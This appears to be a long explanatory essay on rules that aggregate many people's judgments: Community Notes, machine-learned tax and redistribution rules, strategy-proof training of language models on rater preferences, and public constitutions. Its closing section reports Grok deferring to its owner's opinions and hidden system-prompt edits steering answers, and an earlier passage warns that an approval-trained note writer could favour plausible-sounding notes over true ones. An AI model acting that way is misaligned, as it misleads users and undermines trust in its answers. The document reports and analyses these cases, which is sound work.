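Before the new rule went live, Wojcik and colleagues showed posts to a sample of Twitter users, some with notes and some without. Notes chosen by the new rule made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22 per cent for those chosen by the old supermajority rule. Democrats found the new rule's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. The test covered only 38 notes, and the designers were evaluating their own work. In a later survey, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans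 found the selected notes helpful, so a partisan gap remained, although the new rule had narrowed it.

Twitter then ran an experiment on the live site, showing notes to some users chosen at random and hiding them from others. Those who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the post.

A note can't affect how a post spread before the note appeared, so it may reduce total spread much less than it reduces later spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Reposts were 46.1 per cent lower than in the comparison after the note was attached, but only 11.6 per cent lower over the life of the post. The two figures would be consistent if about three quarters of the reposts came before the note.

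*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect by comparing changes in the spread of posts over time. The version published in 2026 covers 237,180 posts and their reposts, according to the University of Giessen. It found that notes reduced subsequent spread by 61.2 per cent and made authors 94.3 per cent more likely to delete the post, but often came too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

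X has tried to reach people who saw a post before a note was added. It already notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to the post, and in July 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said they would get a direct message instead, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*.

The best-known figure on accuracy comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite. The study rated 97 per cent of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But health authorities and journals give note writers good sources on vaccines, and accuracy may well be lower where the sources are in dispute.

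### Organised raters

The rule makes it hard for one side to get a note published alone, but a side can block a note by withholding its approval. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

People have tried to organize ratings on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel owner who asked his more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on one of his posts. The note already had helpful status and lost it about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. They could not observe how many subscribers complied, and notes also lose their status for ordinary reasons, so the appeal may not have caused the change.

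Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, found that coordinated accounts could also push some poor notes past the core model's threshold. They report that X has since introduced countermeasures.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that propose notes. Human volunteers still do all the rating, and the notes are labelled as AI-written. Programs may submit more notes if people like the ones they write. A program with a net success rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500.

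Li and Bakker tested their own program between November 2025 and January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Of the AI notes, 13 per cent appeared, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes. However, X gave the program access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. The AI notes did better on individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, their advantage was about 0.1 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

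SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, also runs its largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which is based on the company's language model Grok. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work at SpaceXAI, report that in June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, while using only 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. It finds promising posts, drafts notes, discards the weaker drafts, and deletes a published proposal if the early ratings look bad. Since their introduction, AI writers have helped raise the daily number of notes shown by 86 per cent. For 42 per cent of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one.

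This partly solves the shortage and the delay. It also changes what the raters are judging, because SpaceXAI trained the main writing model on what people had previously found helpful, which makes cross-group approval its objective. A human volunteer may write a note because it is true, even accepting that it will probably fail, but a model trained on approval will tend to do so only if raters reward truth. It could learn to write notes that sound neutral and cite respectable sources, whether or not those sources support them. The Community Writer includes checks on its sources, but the ratings still decide whether a note appears.

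The operator also gains influence over which posts receive notes. Volunteers can reject a note from the Community Writer, but they can't approve one that it didn't write. Humans can still write notes on any post, and 30 per cent of posts with helpful notes had no AI proposal. The Community Writer's developers, who have published its code, say it has to obey the same quotas as other AI writers.

### What the operator can change

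X can alter the program at any time. If it raised the threshold from 0.40 to 0.65, the second note in the example would disappear even though no rating had changed. It could also add a filter that made notes on certain accounts harder to publish, or change who qualifies as a rater.

Community Notes guards against suspicion mainly by publishing its code and ratings, with a 48-hour delay. Anyone can download them, run the program and compare the result with what appears on the site. For this reason, *What do I think about Community Notes?* (Buterin, 2023) calls the system surprisingly close to "credible neutrality". If X quietly hid a note on its owner's posts, an outsider who reran the program could find the discrepancy. Advertisers and publishers who used Google's exchange could not check it this way.

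Outsiders need the code to know what rule X says it applies, and the ratings to check whether X applied it. Publishing both makes a secret deviation from the rule detectable, but it does not stop X from openly adopting a worse rule. Outsiders also can't tell from the files whether a rating came from a real volunteer or from an account that X created. X sets the terms for using the data and could stop publishing it.

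Publishing the files lets people who want to manipulate the ratings study them, but it also let Selvam and colleagues find the weakness in the core model.

### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes based on X's open-source program. Unlike a fact-checker's verdict, a note does not reduce a post's distribution or penalise its author.

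Meta's Community Notes started slowly. The Decoder reported that about 900 notes appeared in the first six months, and Meta said in September 2025 that it published around 6 per cent of those proposed. Fact-checkers point out that Meta put their labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. The comparison favours the fact-checkers, because Meta could attach one fact-check to many copies of a claim.

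By September 2026, Meta counted 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges calculates that this is 0.036 notes per contributor and objects that none of the figures measure effectiveness (*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 2026). Mantzarlis found that notes on Instagram covered only 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). After the American midterm elections in November, Mantzarlis found that volunteers had put notes on politicians' posts, but that some of the notes did not check facts (*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, 2026).

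Meta is now testing notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, using X's method but without X's openness. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) complained that neither Meta nor TikTok, which has a similar system, publishes the data researchers need to verify how people contribute. Users in those countries will have to trust that Meta applies the rule as described.

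## Tax and redistribution rules learned by machine

Community Notes fits its numbers to millions of ratings, but engineers chose the formula and the threshold that determine which notes appear. In two experiments published in 2022, researchers chose an objective and had a learning system find the rule. One system set income taxes for simulated workers, and the other divided money among real people and was trained to win their votes.

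### Workers and a planner that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy in which four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A worker earns 10 to 30 coins per house, depending on its skill. Its reward rises with its coins, with diminishing returns, and falls with its effort. The least skilled workers learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build.

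Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a program called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner has data on what the workers own and trade but not on how skilled they are. A tax on skill would give nobody a reason to work less, but the planner can tax only income.

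Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought a higher reward. Training them together is difficult, because a change in taxes alters what pays for the workers, and a change in their behaviour alters which taxes work best. If an untrained planner sets high rates early on, the workers lose by making an effort and learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

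1. The workers train for 50 million steps without taxes, while the cost of effort rises to its full level.
2. Taxes begin. The planner picks rates almost at random, below a cap that slowly rises, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
3. The randomness fades, and the planner starts adjusting its rates to increase its own reward. The workers keep adapting to it. The second and third stages together last a billion steps.

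### Equality times productivity

In one version of the experiment, the planner's reward was productivity, meaning the workers' total coins, multiplied by equality:

equality = 1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total coins)

Here N is the number of workers and Cᵢ is the number of coins worker i holds. Equality is 1 if all workers hold the same amount and 0 if one worker holds everything. In another version, the planner maximised an average of the workers' rewards that gave more weight to poorer workers.

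Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax, with a version of the American federal schedule of 2018, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society gives to money held by people above a certain income, and a describes the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity, e, is roughly the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the tax rate is 31 per cent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12 per cent with an elasticity of 3.

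In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision and nobody trades, Saez's formula is optimal, and the planner learned nearly the same rates. In the trading economy with four workers, the learned taxes scored at least 12 per cent higher than Saez's on equality times productivity, and 8 per cent higher on the weighted average. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent respectively.

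The comparison was fair to Saez's formula because Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticity values and used the one that made it perform best. With four workers, that value was about 3, while a standard estimate from the simulated data was 0.87. They attribute much of the difference to trade. When the planner raised the rate on a high bracket that only the best builder reached, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

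### Shifting income between years

The high earners also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Suppose a worker pays 60 per cent on its first 100 coins each year and 20 per cent on anything above that. If it earns 100 coins in each of two years, it pays 120 in tax. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays only 80. If the two rates are swapped, it pays 40 on the steady earnings and 80 on the uneven ones. So the simulated workers shifted income under the learned taxes and Saez's, which both had falling rates over part of the income range, but not under the American schedule, where rates only rise.

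Nobody programmed this strategy, and it breaks no rule, since the workers cannot hide income. It reduced the planner's revenue, but the learned taxes still raised the most and scored highest. A legislature could have stopped income shifting by taxing people on their average income over several years, but Zheng and colleagues had let the planner choose only the rates.

### A rule trained to win votes

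In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave a learning system a different objective. Groups of four people played an investment game online for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, such as 4 (in some groups all four received 10). Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

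There were three main rival rules. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to contribution ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 3.9 | 7.8 |

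Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes, so contributions decline over time. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example gets back less than she contributes, and richer players in the experiment contributed less when the others were poorer.

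Koster and colleagues used about 4,000 records of earlier play to train neural networks that imitated human players. The system then adjusted its rule to win more of the imitators' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival in a simulated tournament. The imitators voted according to their payout as a share of their starting coins, which had best predicted people's votes in pilot games. One coin paid to a player who started with 2 coins therefore influenced the imitators' votes as much as five coins paid to the player who started with 10.

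New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a rival, in varying order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. This is the same as drawing one ballot at random, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
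|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely selfish simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The paper reports a sample of 2,508 people for the first three comparisons, although the votes add up to 3,260. In the most unequal groups, the learned rule won 47.4 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned 2 pounds per vote.

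The learned rule mostly follows the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half of her coins. It doesn't use information from earlier rounds, so Koster and colleagues could chart how the division depends on what the richer and poorer players contribute.

### What each objective counts

Equality times productivity favors the poor, because it is equivalent to a weighted sum of incomes in which lower incomes count more. For three people, it equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one, and the highest income has no weight. An extra coin for the richest person raises productivity but lowers equality by just enough to leave the product unchanged. For four people, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The planner still has a reason to keep the richest worker productive, because that worker's taxes and purchases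 help the others.

Suppose Dina is a skilled builder, and Emil and Fay sell her materials. They can choose between three taxes, and Dina works less as the tax rises. The table shows what each person has after tax and redistribution.

| Tax | Dina | Emil | Fay | Total | Equality | Equality × total | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 30 | 30 | 180 | 0.50 | 90 | Dina |
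| Moderate | 70 | 40 | 40 | 150 | 0.80 | 120 | nobody |
| Heavy | 15 | 45 | 45 | 105 | 0.71 | 75 | Emil and Fay |

A designer who cared only about the total would pick the light tax. A planner that maximises equality times productivity picks the moderate tax, and one that maximises votes picks the heavy tax, which beats either of the others by two votes to one. Compared with the moderate tax, the heavy tax leaves Emil and Fay each 5 coins better off and Dina 55 coins worse off.

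The choice of formula affected how taxes ranked in the simulations too. Saez's taxes always beat the American schedule on the average weighted towards the poor, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the ranking of the learned taxes depends on the measure of welfare.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could produce a "tyranny of the majority". In their game the richer player had some protection, because she could stop contributing. When a rule trained on selfish simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. A minority with little to withhold would not have this protection. They suggest adding safeguards for minorities to the training objective, similar to those in many countries' laws.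 But the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give those safeguards, a choice that voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Simulated taxpayers and real people

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues say their method avoids this problem because the simulated workers adapt to every tax the planner tries. But it does so only for behaviour that the simulation allows. A real builder facing a high tax might emigrate or hide her income, whereas a simulated one can only move around the grid, trade, build or do nothing.

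A second objection is that real people don't behave like workers trained to maximise a reward. Zheng and colleagues answer that rational behaviour is a reasonable assumption for taxes, where the stakes are high and people face the same decision repeatedly. They also say their results are not ready for real-world use. Koster and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human players to the one trained on rational players. But when everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

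*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the tax study, tested one fixed schedule taken from the learned taxes on Americans recruited online, who played for money in groups of four. The schedule did about as well as Saez's taxes on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It beat all three alternatives tested on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. But some players blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

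Zheng and colleagues had also switched off trading, because they couldn't find an interface that people could use easily enough. The trial therefore couldn't test whether the planner's main advantage over Saez, its ability to allow for the effects of trade, carries over to people. The 2022 article omits the trial. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include researchers from both experiments, calls the trial's results "somewhat equivocal".

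Training on human data is difficult because a designer needs a good model of how people will respond to a rule, but can't observe their response until the rule exists. Tacchetti and colleagues describe HCMD-zero, a method that handles this in stages. It starts with random rules for the investment game, records how people play and vote, trains a better rule on models that imitate those people, and tries that rule on a new group. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong alternatives designed by humans. This is better evidence than a simulation would give, but it comes from a game with four players and a few coins.

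### Planners built on language models

More recent systems use language models as both planner and taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers, each with a short biography based on American census data. The planner reads the results of past taxes and proposes changes to the rates. In the main comparison, the planner raised the welfare score 93 per cent above that of the American schedule, while taxes based on Saez's approach raised it by 114 per cent. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says the planner improves on Saez's taxes. The comparison somewhat favours Saez, because the search for his taxes began from the planner's solution.

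Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect a planner each year. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and kept the third about 25 per cent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with these changes.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over ten years and found that taxes set by a language model eventually scored higher than both Saez's taxes and the American schedule on equality multiplied by productivity. The economy without taxes was the least productive in this simulation but the most productive in Zheng and colleagues'. This disagreement makes it hard to trust either simulation's ranking of taxes. Neither language-model study tested its taxes on people.

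### A model without a lobby

In all these simulations, nobody can pay the planner for a lower rate or lobby the researchers to change its objective. Public choice theorists would expect people to try both once the stakes were real. Dina's friends, for example, could get the light tax by persuading the designer to have the planner maximise total income.

A lobby could also try to influence the simulation instead of the objective. In the example using Saez's formula, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 cut the tax rate from 31 to 12 per cent. A lobby for high earners could seek the same result by arguing that the simulated rich should be quicker to stop working when taxes rise. The argument might be correct, but few outsiders could judge it.

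Zheng and colleagues recognise that somebody could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and use the machine's authority to justify the result. They recommend publishing the code and making any real policy fully transparent. Outsiders could then rerun the training, but they might still not understand the result. In the main four-worker economy, the learned rates are highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and Zheng and colleagues say that their learned schedules cannot be explained intuitively. A favour hidden in such a schedule would be harder to spot than one in Koster and colleagues' rule, which fits on a chart. Koster and colleagues would leave policy decisions to elected representatives and use their method only to develop proposals.

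Participants can also influence a learned rule during its training. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know a system will learn from their behaviour may change that behaviour to get a rule that favours them. In the investment game, richer players could refuse to contribute whenever their payouts fell, so that the system learned to pay them more. They would lose some coins during training and recover them later. Koster and colleagues' players had little reason to do this, because the researchers tried to stop anyone from taking part twice. Taxpayers would have a much stronger reason, since they would live under the rule they helped to train.

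## Training a language model on many people's preferences

Like those taxpayers, people who rate a language model's answers may live for years with the rule they help train, so they have a reason to answer strategically.

### Ratings and instructions

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

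1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88 per cent chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

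Written instructions also shape a model's behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model judges and revises answers using a written list of principles. After training, the operator can add a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation. Anyone with access to the prompt can change it in minutes, and the change can reach every user at once.

Suppose a city uses a model to summarise residents' objections to a new road. The raters' tastes affect which objections seem reasonable, and one line in the system prompt could make the model leave out objections from one neighbourhood. The official who reads the summary would not see either influence.

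### The mean and the median

Suppose five raters choose how cautious a model should be. They want settings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each likes a setting less the further it is from the one she wants. If the developer uses the mean of their reports, the model is set to 4. But if the last rater reports 16 instead of 6, the mean becomes 6, exactly what she wants. Capping reports at 10 would limit her to a mean of 4.8, but she would still gain by exaggerating.

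The median, or middle report, stays at 4 whether she reports 6, 16 or 1,000. She can move it only by reporting less than 4, which takes it further from 6. The raters who want 2 and 3 can move it only by reporting more than 4, which takes it further from what they want, and the rater in the middle already has what she wants. So the median is strategy-proof for preferences of this kind, which economists call single-peaked.

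The median even resists collusion, which defeated the footbridge tax. No group of raters can misreport together in a way that benefits all of them. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this result to the economist Hervé Moulin. Fake raters can still move the median, however. Two extra accounts reporting 6 would move it to 5, and four would move it to 6. The median also ignores how strongly people feel, so a rater who would suffer badly at a setting of 4 counts no more than one who barely minds.

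### Exaggerating with comparisons

Raters who only pick the better of two answers can't report a number such as 16, but they can still exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, pooling their comparisons can amount to a Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how many comparisons it wins.

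Suppose five raters compare three answers in pairs. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who favour B falsely rank C, everyone's true last choice, above A, then A's wins fall to 6 and B comes first with 7.

Taking medians doesn't solve the problem once a model's behaviour has more than one dimension. Suppose three raters say how much weight the model should give to accuracy and to brevity, and the developer takes the median weight for each quality.

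| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Median | 2 | 5 |

The model can answer in a thorough style, which scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, or in a short style, which scores 3 and 5. With the median weights, the short style wins by 31 to 26. Rater 1 prefers the thorough style, which scores 50 with her own weights, against 40 for the short style. She can't raise the median weight on accuracy, because her report is already above it. But if she reports a weight of 2 for brevity instead of 5, both medians are 2 and the thorough style wins by 20 to 16.

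The lie works because the model has to trade accuracy against brevity. If it could be as accurate as the thorough style and as brief as the short one, it would be, and rater 1 would gain nothing by lying.

### What strategy-proof training costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that two existing methods for training on diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, she claims to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including her.

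They also proved that strategy-proof methods can perform badly even when everyone is honest. In the worst case, any such method gives k raters at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, and collecting more comparisons does not raise this limit. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one rater or always choose between the same two options.

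Suppose each of ten raters has a favorite answer worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that follows one rater picks her favorite, for an average benefit of 0.1. Choosing the rater at random doesn't raise this average, because every rater would pick her own favorite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for a better result:

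1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight she gives to each feature of an answer, and works out a range of weights that are consistent with her choices.
2. It takes the median weight for each feature, allowing every rater's weights to vary within her range.
3. It scores each way the model could behave by the least favourable of these medians, and picks the one with the best score.

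With k raters, d features and n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Both terms shrink if there are many raters and each makes enough comparisons. But if the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, which is a lot to ask of volunteers in a public consultation.

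The theorem does not apply to this method because the method assumes that the model can combine features freely, without trade-offs like the one between accuracy and brevity. Such trade-offs are common in public decisions, so the guarantee may not hold where governments would most want it.

### Paying for influence, or earning it

Payments offer another way round the theorem. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of training one model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports its size and how much it values each possible answer, and the developer maximises the total value while keeping the model close to the original.

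Without charges, a group that values every answer, but not equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues showed that under a version of the VCG payment, each group does best by reporting honestly. A hospital that pulls the model towards its own speciality pays for what the other hospitals lose. The charge has the same weaknesses as the footbridge tax, because it measures preferences by willingness to pay and hospitals could get around it by colluding. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

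Developers could also pay the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions peer prediction, a group of older schemes that can reward honest opinions even when nobody can check the answers directly.

Hao and Duan use influence as the reward instead. In their model, drivers tell a navigation service whether a route is congested, and some exaggerate to gain more influence. Road sensors later show whether the route was congested, and the service adjusts each driver's weight according to her accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by reporting honestly. Compared with relying on the most accurate driver, the service's total shortfall grows only with the square root of time, so its average shortfall approaches zero. If the service used the median report, the average shortfall might not approach zero, because the median never gives the most accurate driver more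 weight than the rest.

Weighting people by their accuracy works for questions about traffic because somebody can check the answers later. There is no comparable way to measure whether a tax is fair, so a government that weighted citizens by their "accuracy" on such questions would first have to decide who was right.

### Ordinary training as a lottery

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that more rules are strategy-proof in a simpler setting. The model chooses between two options at a time, and each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. If a vote decides each choice and extra support never hurts an option, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

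Drawing a rater at random and following her is also strategy-proof. The developer doesn't need a separate model of each rater, because Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can produce the same average benefit for everyone as the random draw, or come as close as desired, by giving different answers with suitable probabilities.

They also showed that ordinary pooled training resembles such a lottery. If the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on each person is the same as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied her choice. This equivalence makes ordinary training strategy-proof when raters always choose the option they prefer.

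This result is compatible with the Borda example because the two concern different uses of the ratings. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, the model reproduces the raters' divided opinions, so a rater who falsely ranks C above A only makes the model choose C over A more often. If a developer instead trains the model to give the single highest-scoring answer, the ratings determine one winner, and a rater can benefit from lying about C.

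The lottery can cause large losses when a few people care much more than the rest. If nine raters slightly prefer an answer that would do the tenth serious harm, the lottery picks that answer nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss has no limit. But the loss was moderate in the four sets of real choices they examined, which were about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers.

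The data on language model answers came from 2,387 people. Some of them fared worse than if the model had chosen at random, whether it followed the lottery, ordinary training or a rule that maximised total benefit. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum benefit for each person, though this lowers the average benefit somewhat. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them, and point out that ordinary training already gives developers similar power through the choice of raters. A developer can get the kind of model it wants without bribing raters if it can hire people who already agree with it.

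### Ratings without a preference behind them

Strategy-proofness assumes that raters know what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many ratings express no real preference, especially on the complex, value-laden questions that matter most. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which raters failed to notice that researchers had swapped their choices. Reward models absorbed the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard measures of their quality.

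An incentive to be honest doesn't help when a rater has no opinion to report. The experiments also suggest that raters could not be relied on to tell whether an operator had altered their ratings, as the dishonest operator did with Ben's report on the footbridge.

### A constitution written by the public

A developer can also ask the public for principles instead of ratings. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about a thousand American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The organisers recruited participants instead of letting anyone join, which made it harder for a lobby to fill the vote with its supporters.

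The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that the model trained on it performed as well as or better than the model trained on Anthropic's text, but cautions that the process was a kind of majority rule. A principle that a minority strongly opposed could govern the answers that minority received. The same objection applies to Koster and colleagues' vote-winning system.

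According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select proposals, then grouped and rewrote them by hand to produce the final text. The four people who did this work also led the project, according to the paper's statement of contributions. Rewriting was probably unavoidable, since a thousand people produce many overlapping and badly worded proposals, but it gave the organisers influence over what the principles meant.

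Anthropic also kept the final say over its products, so it was not obliged to adopt any of the project's principles. It later added one, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *C3AI* points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow individual principles. Even if a developer adopts the principles the public voted for, its model may not follow them.

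### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network X. In February 2025 users discovered that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

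Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction that Grok should never display it. Babuschkin said the instruction was only meant to stop the prompt's text from appearing in answers by accident.

On 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. According to Neowin (2025), the company did not say who was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review of changes and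 have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it consulted a wider range of sources and wrote a long comparison.

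The prompt contained no mention of Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so its reasoning often referred to Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

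According to xAI, individual employees caused the first two incidents and nobody intended the third, but outsiders can't verify this. The July incident is the hardest to guard against because the model came to defer to its owner without written instruction to do so.

### What could restrain the operator

Publishing prompts helped in February, when users found the offending line and xAI removed it. But readers need to know that the published text is the one in use. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI partly blamed an instruction that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was not in the prompt history xAI had published. He recommended that xAI publish new prompts automatically instead of having employees do it by hand.

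A change log makes it easier to see what instructions were added and when. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned Anthropic's published prompts into a history that lets anyone compare versions. This is possible only when developers publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) examined eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI did so for their leading models. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major developer to publish prompts for its chat products. It is unclear whether xAI had stopped publishing its prompts or Willison did not count it.

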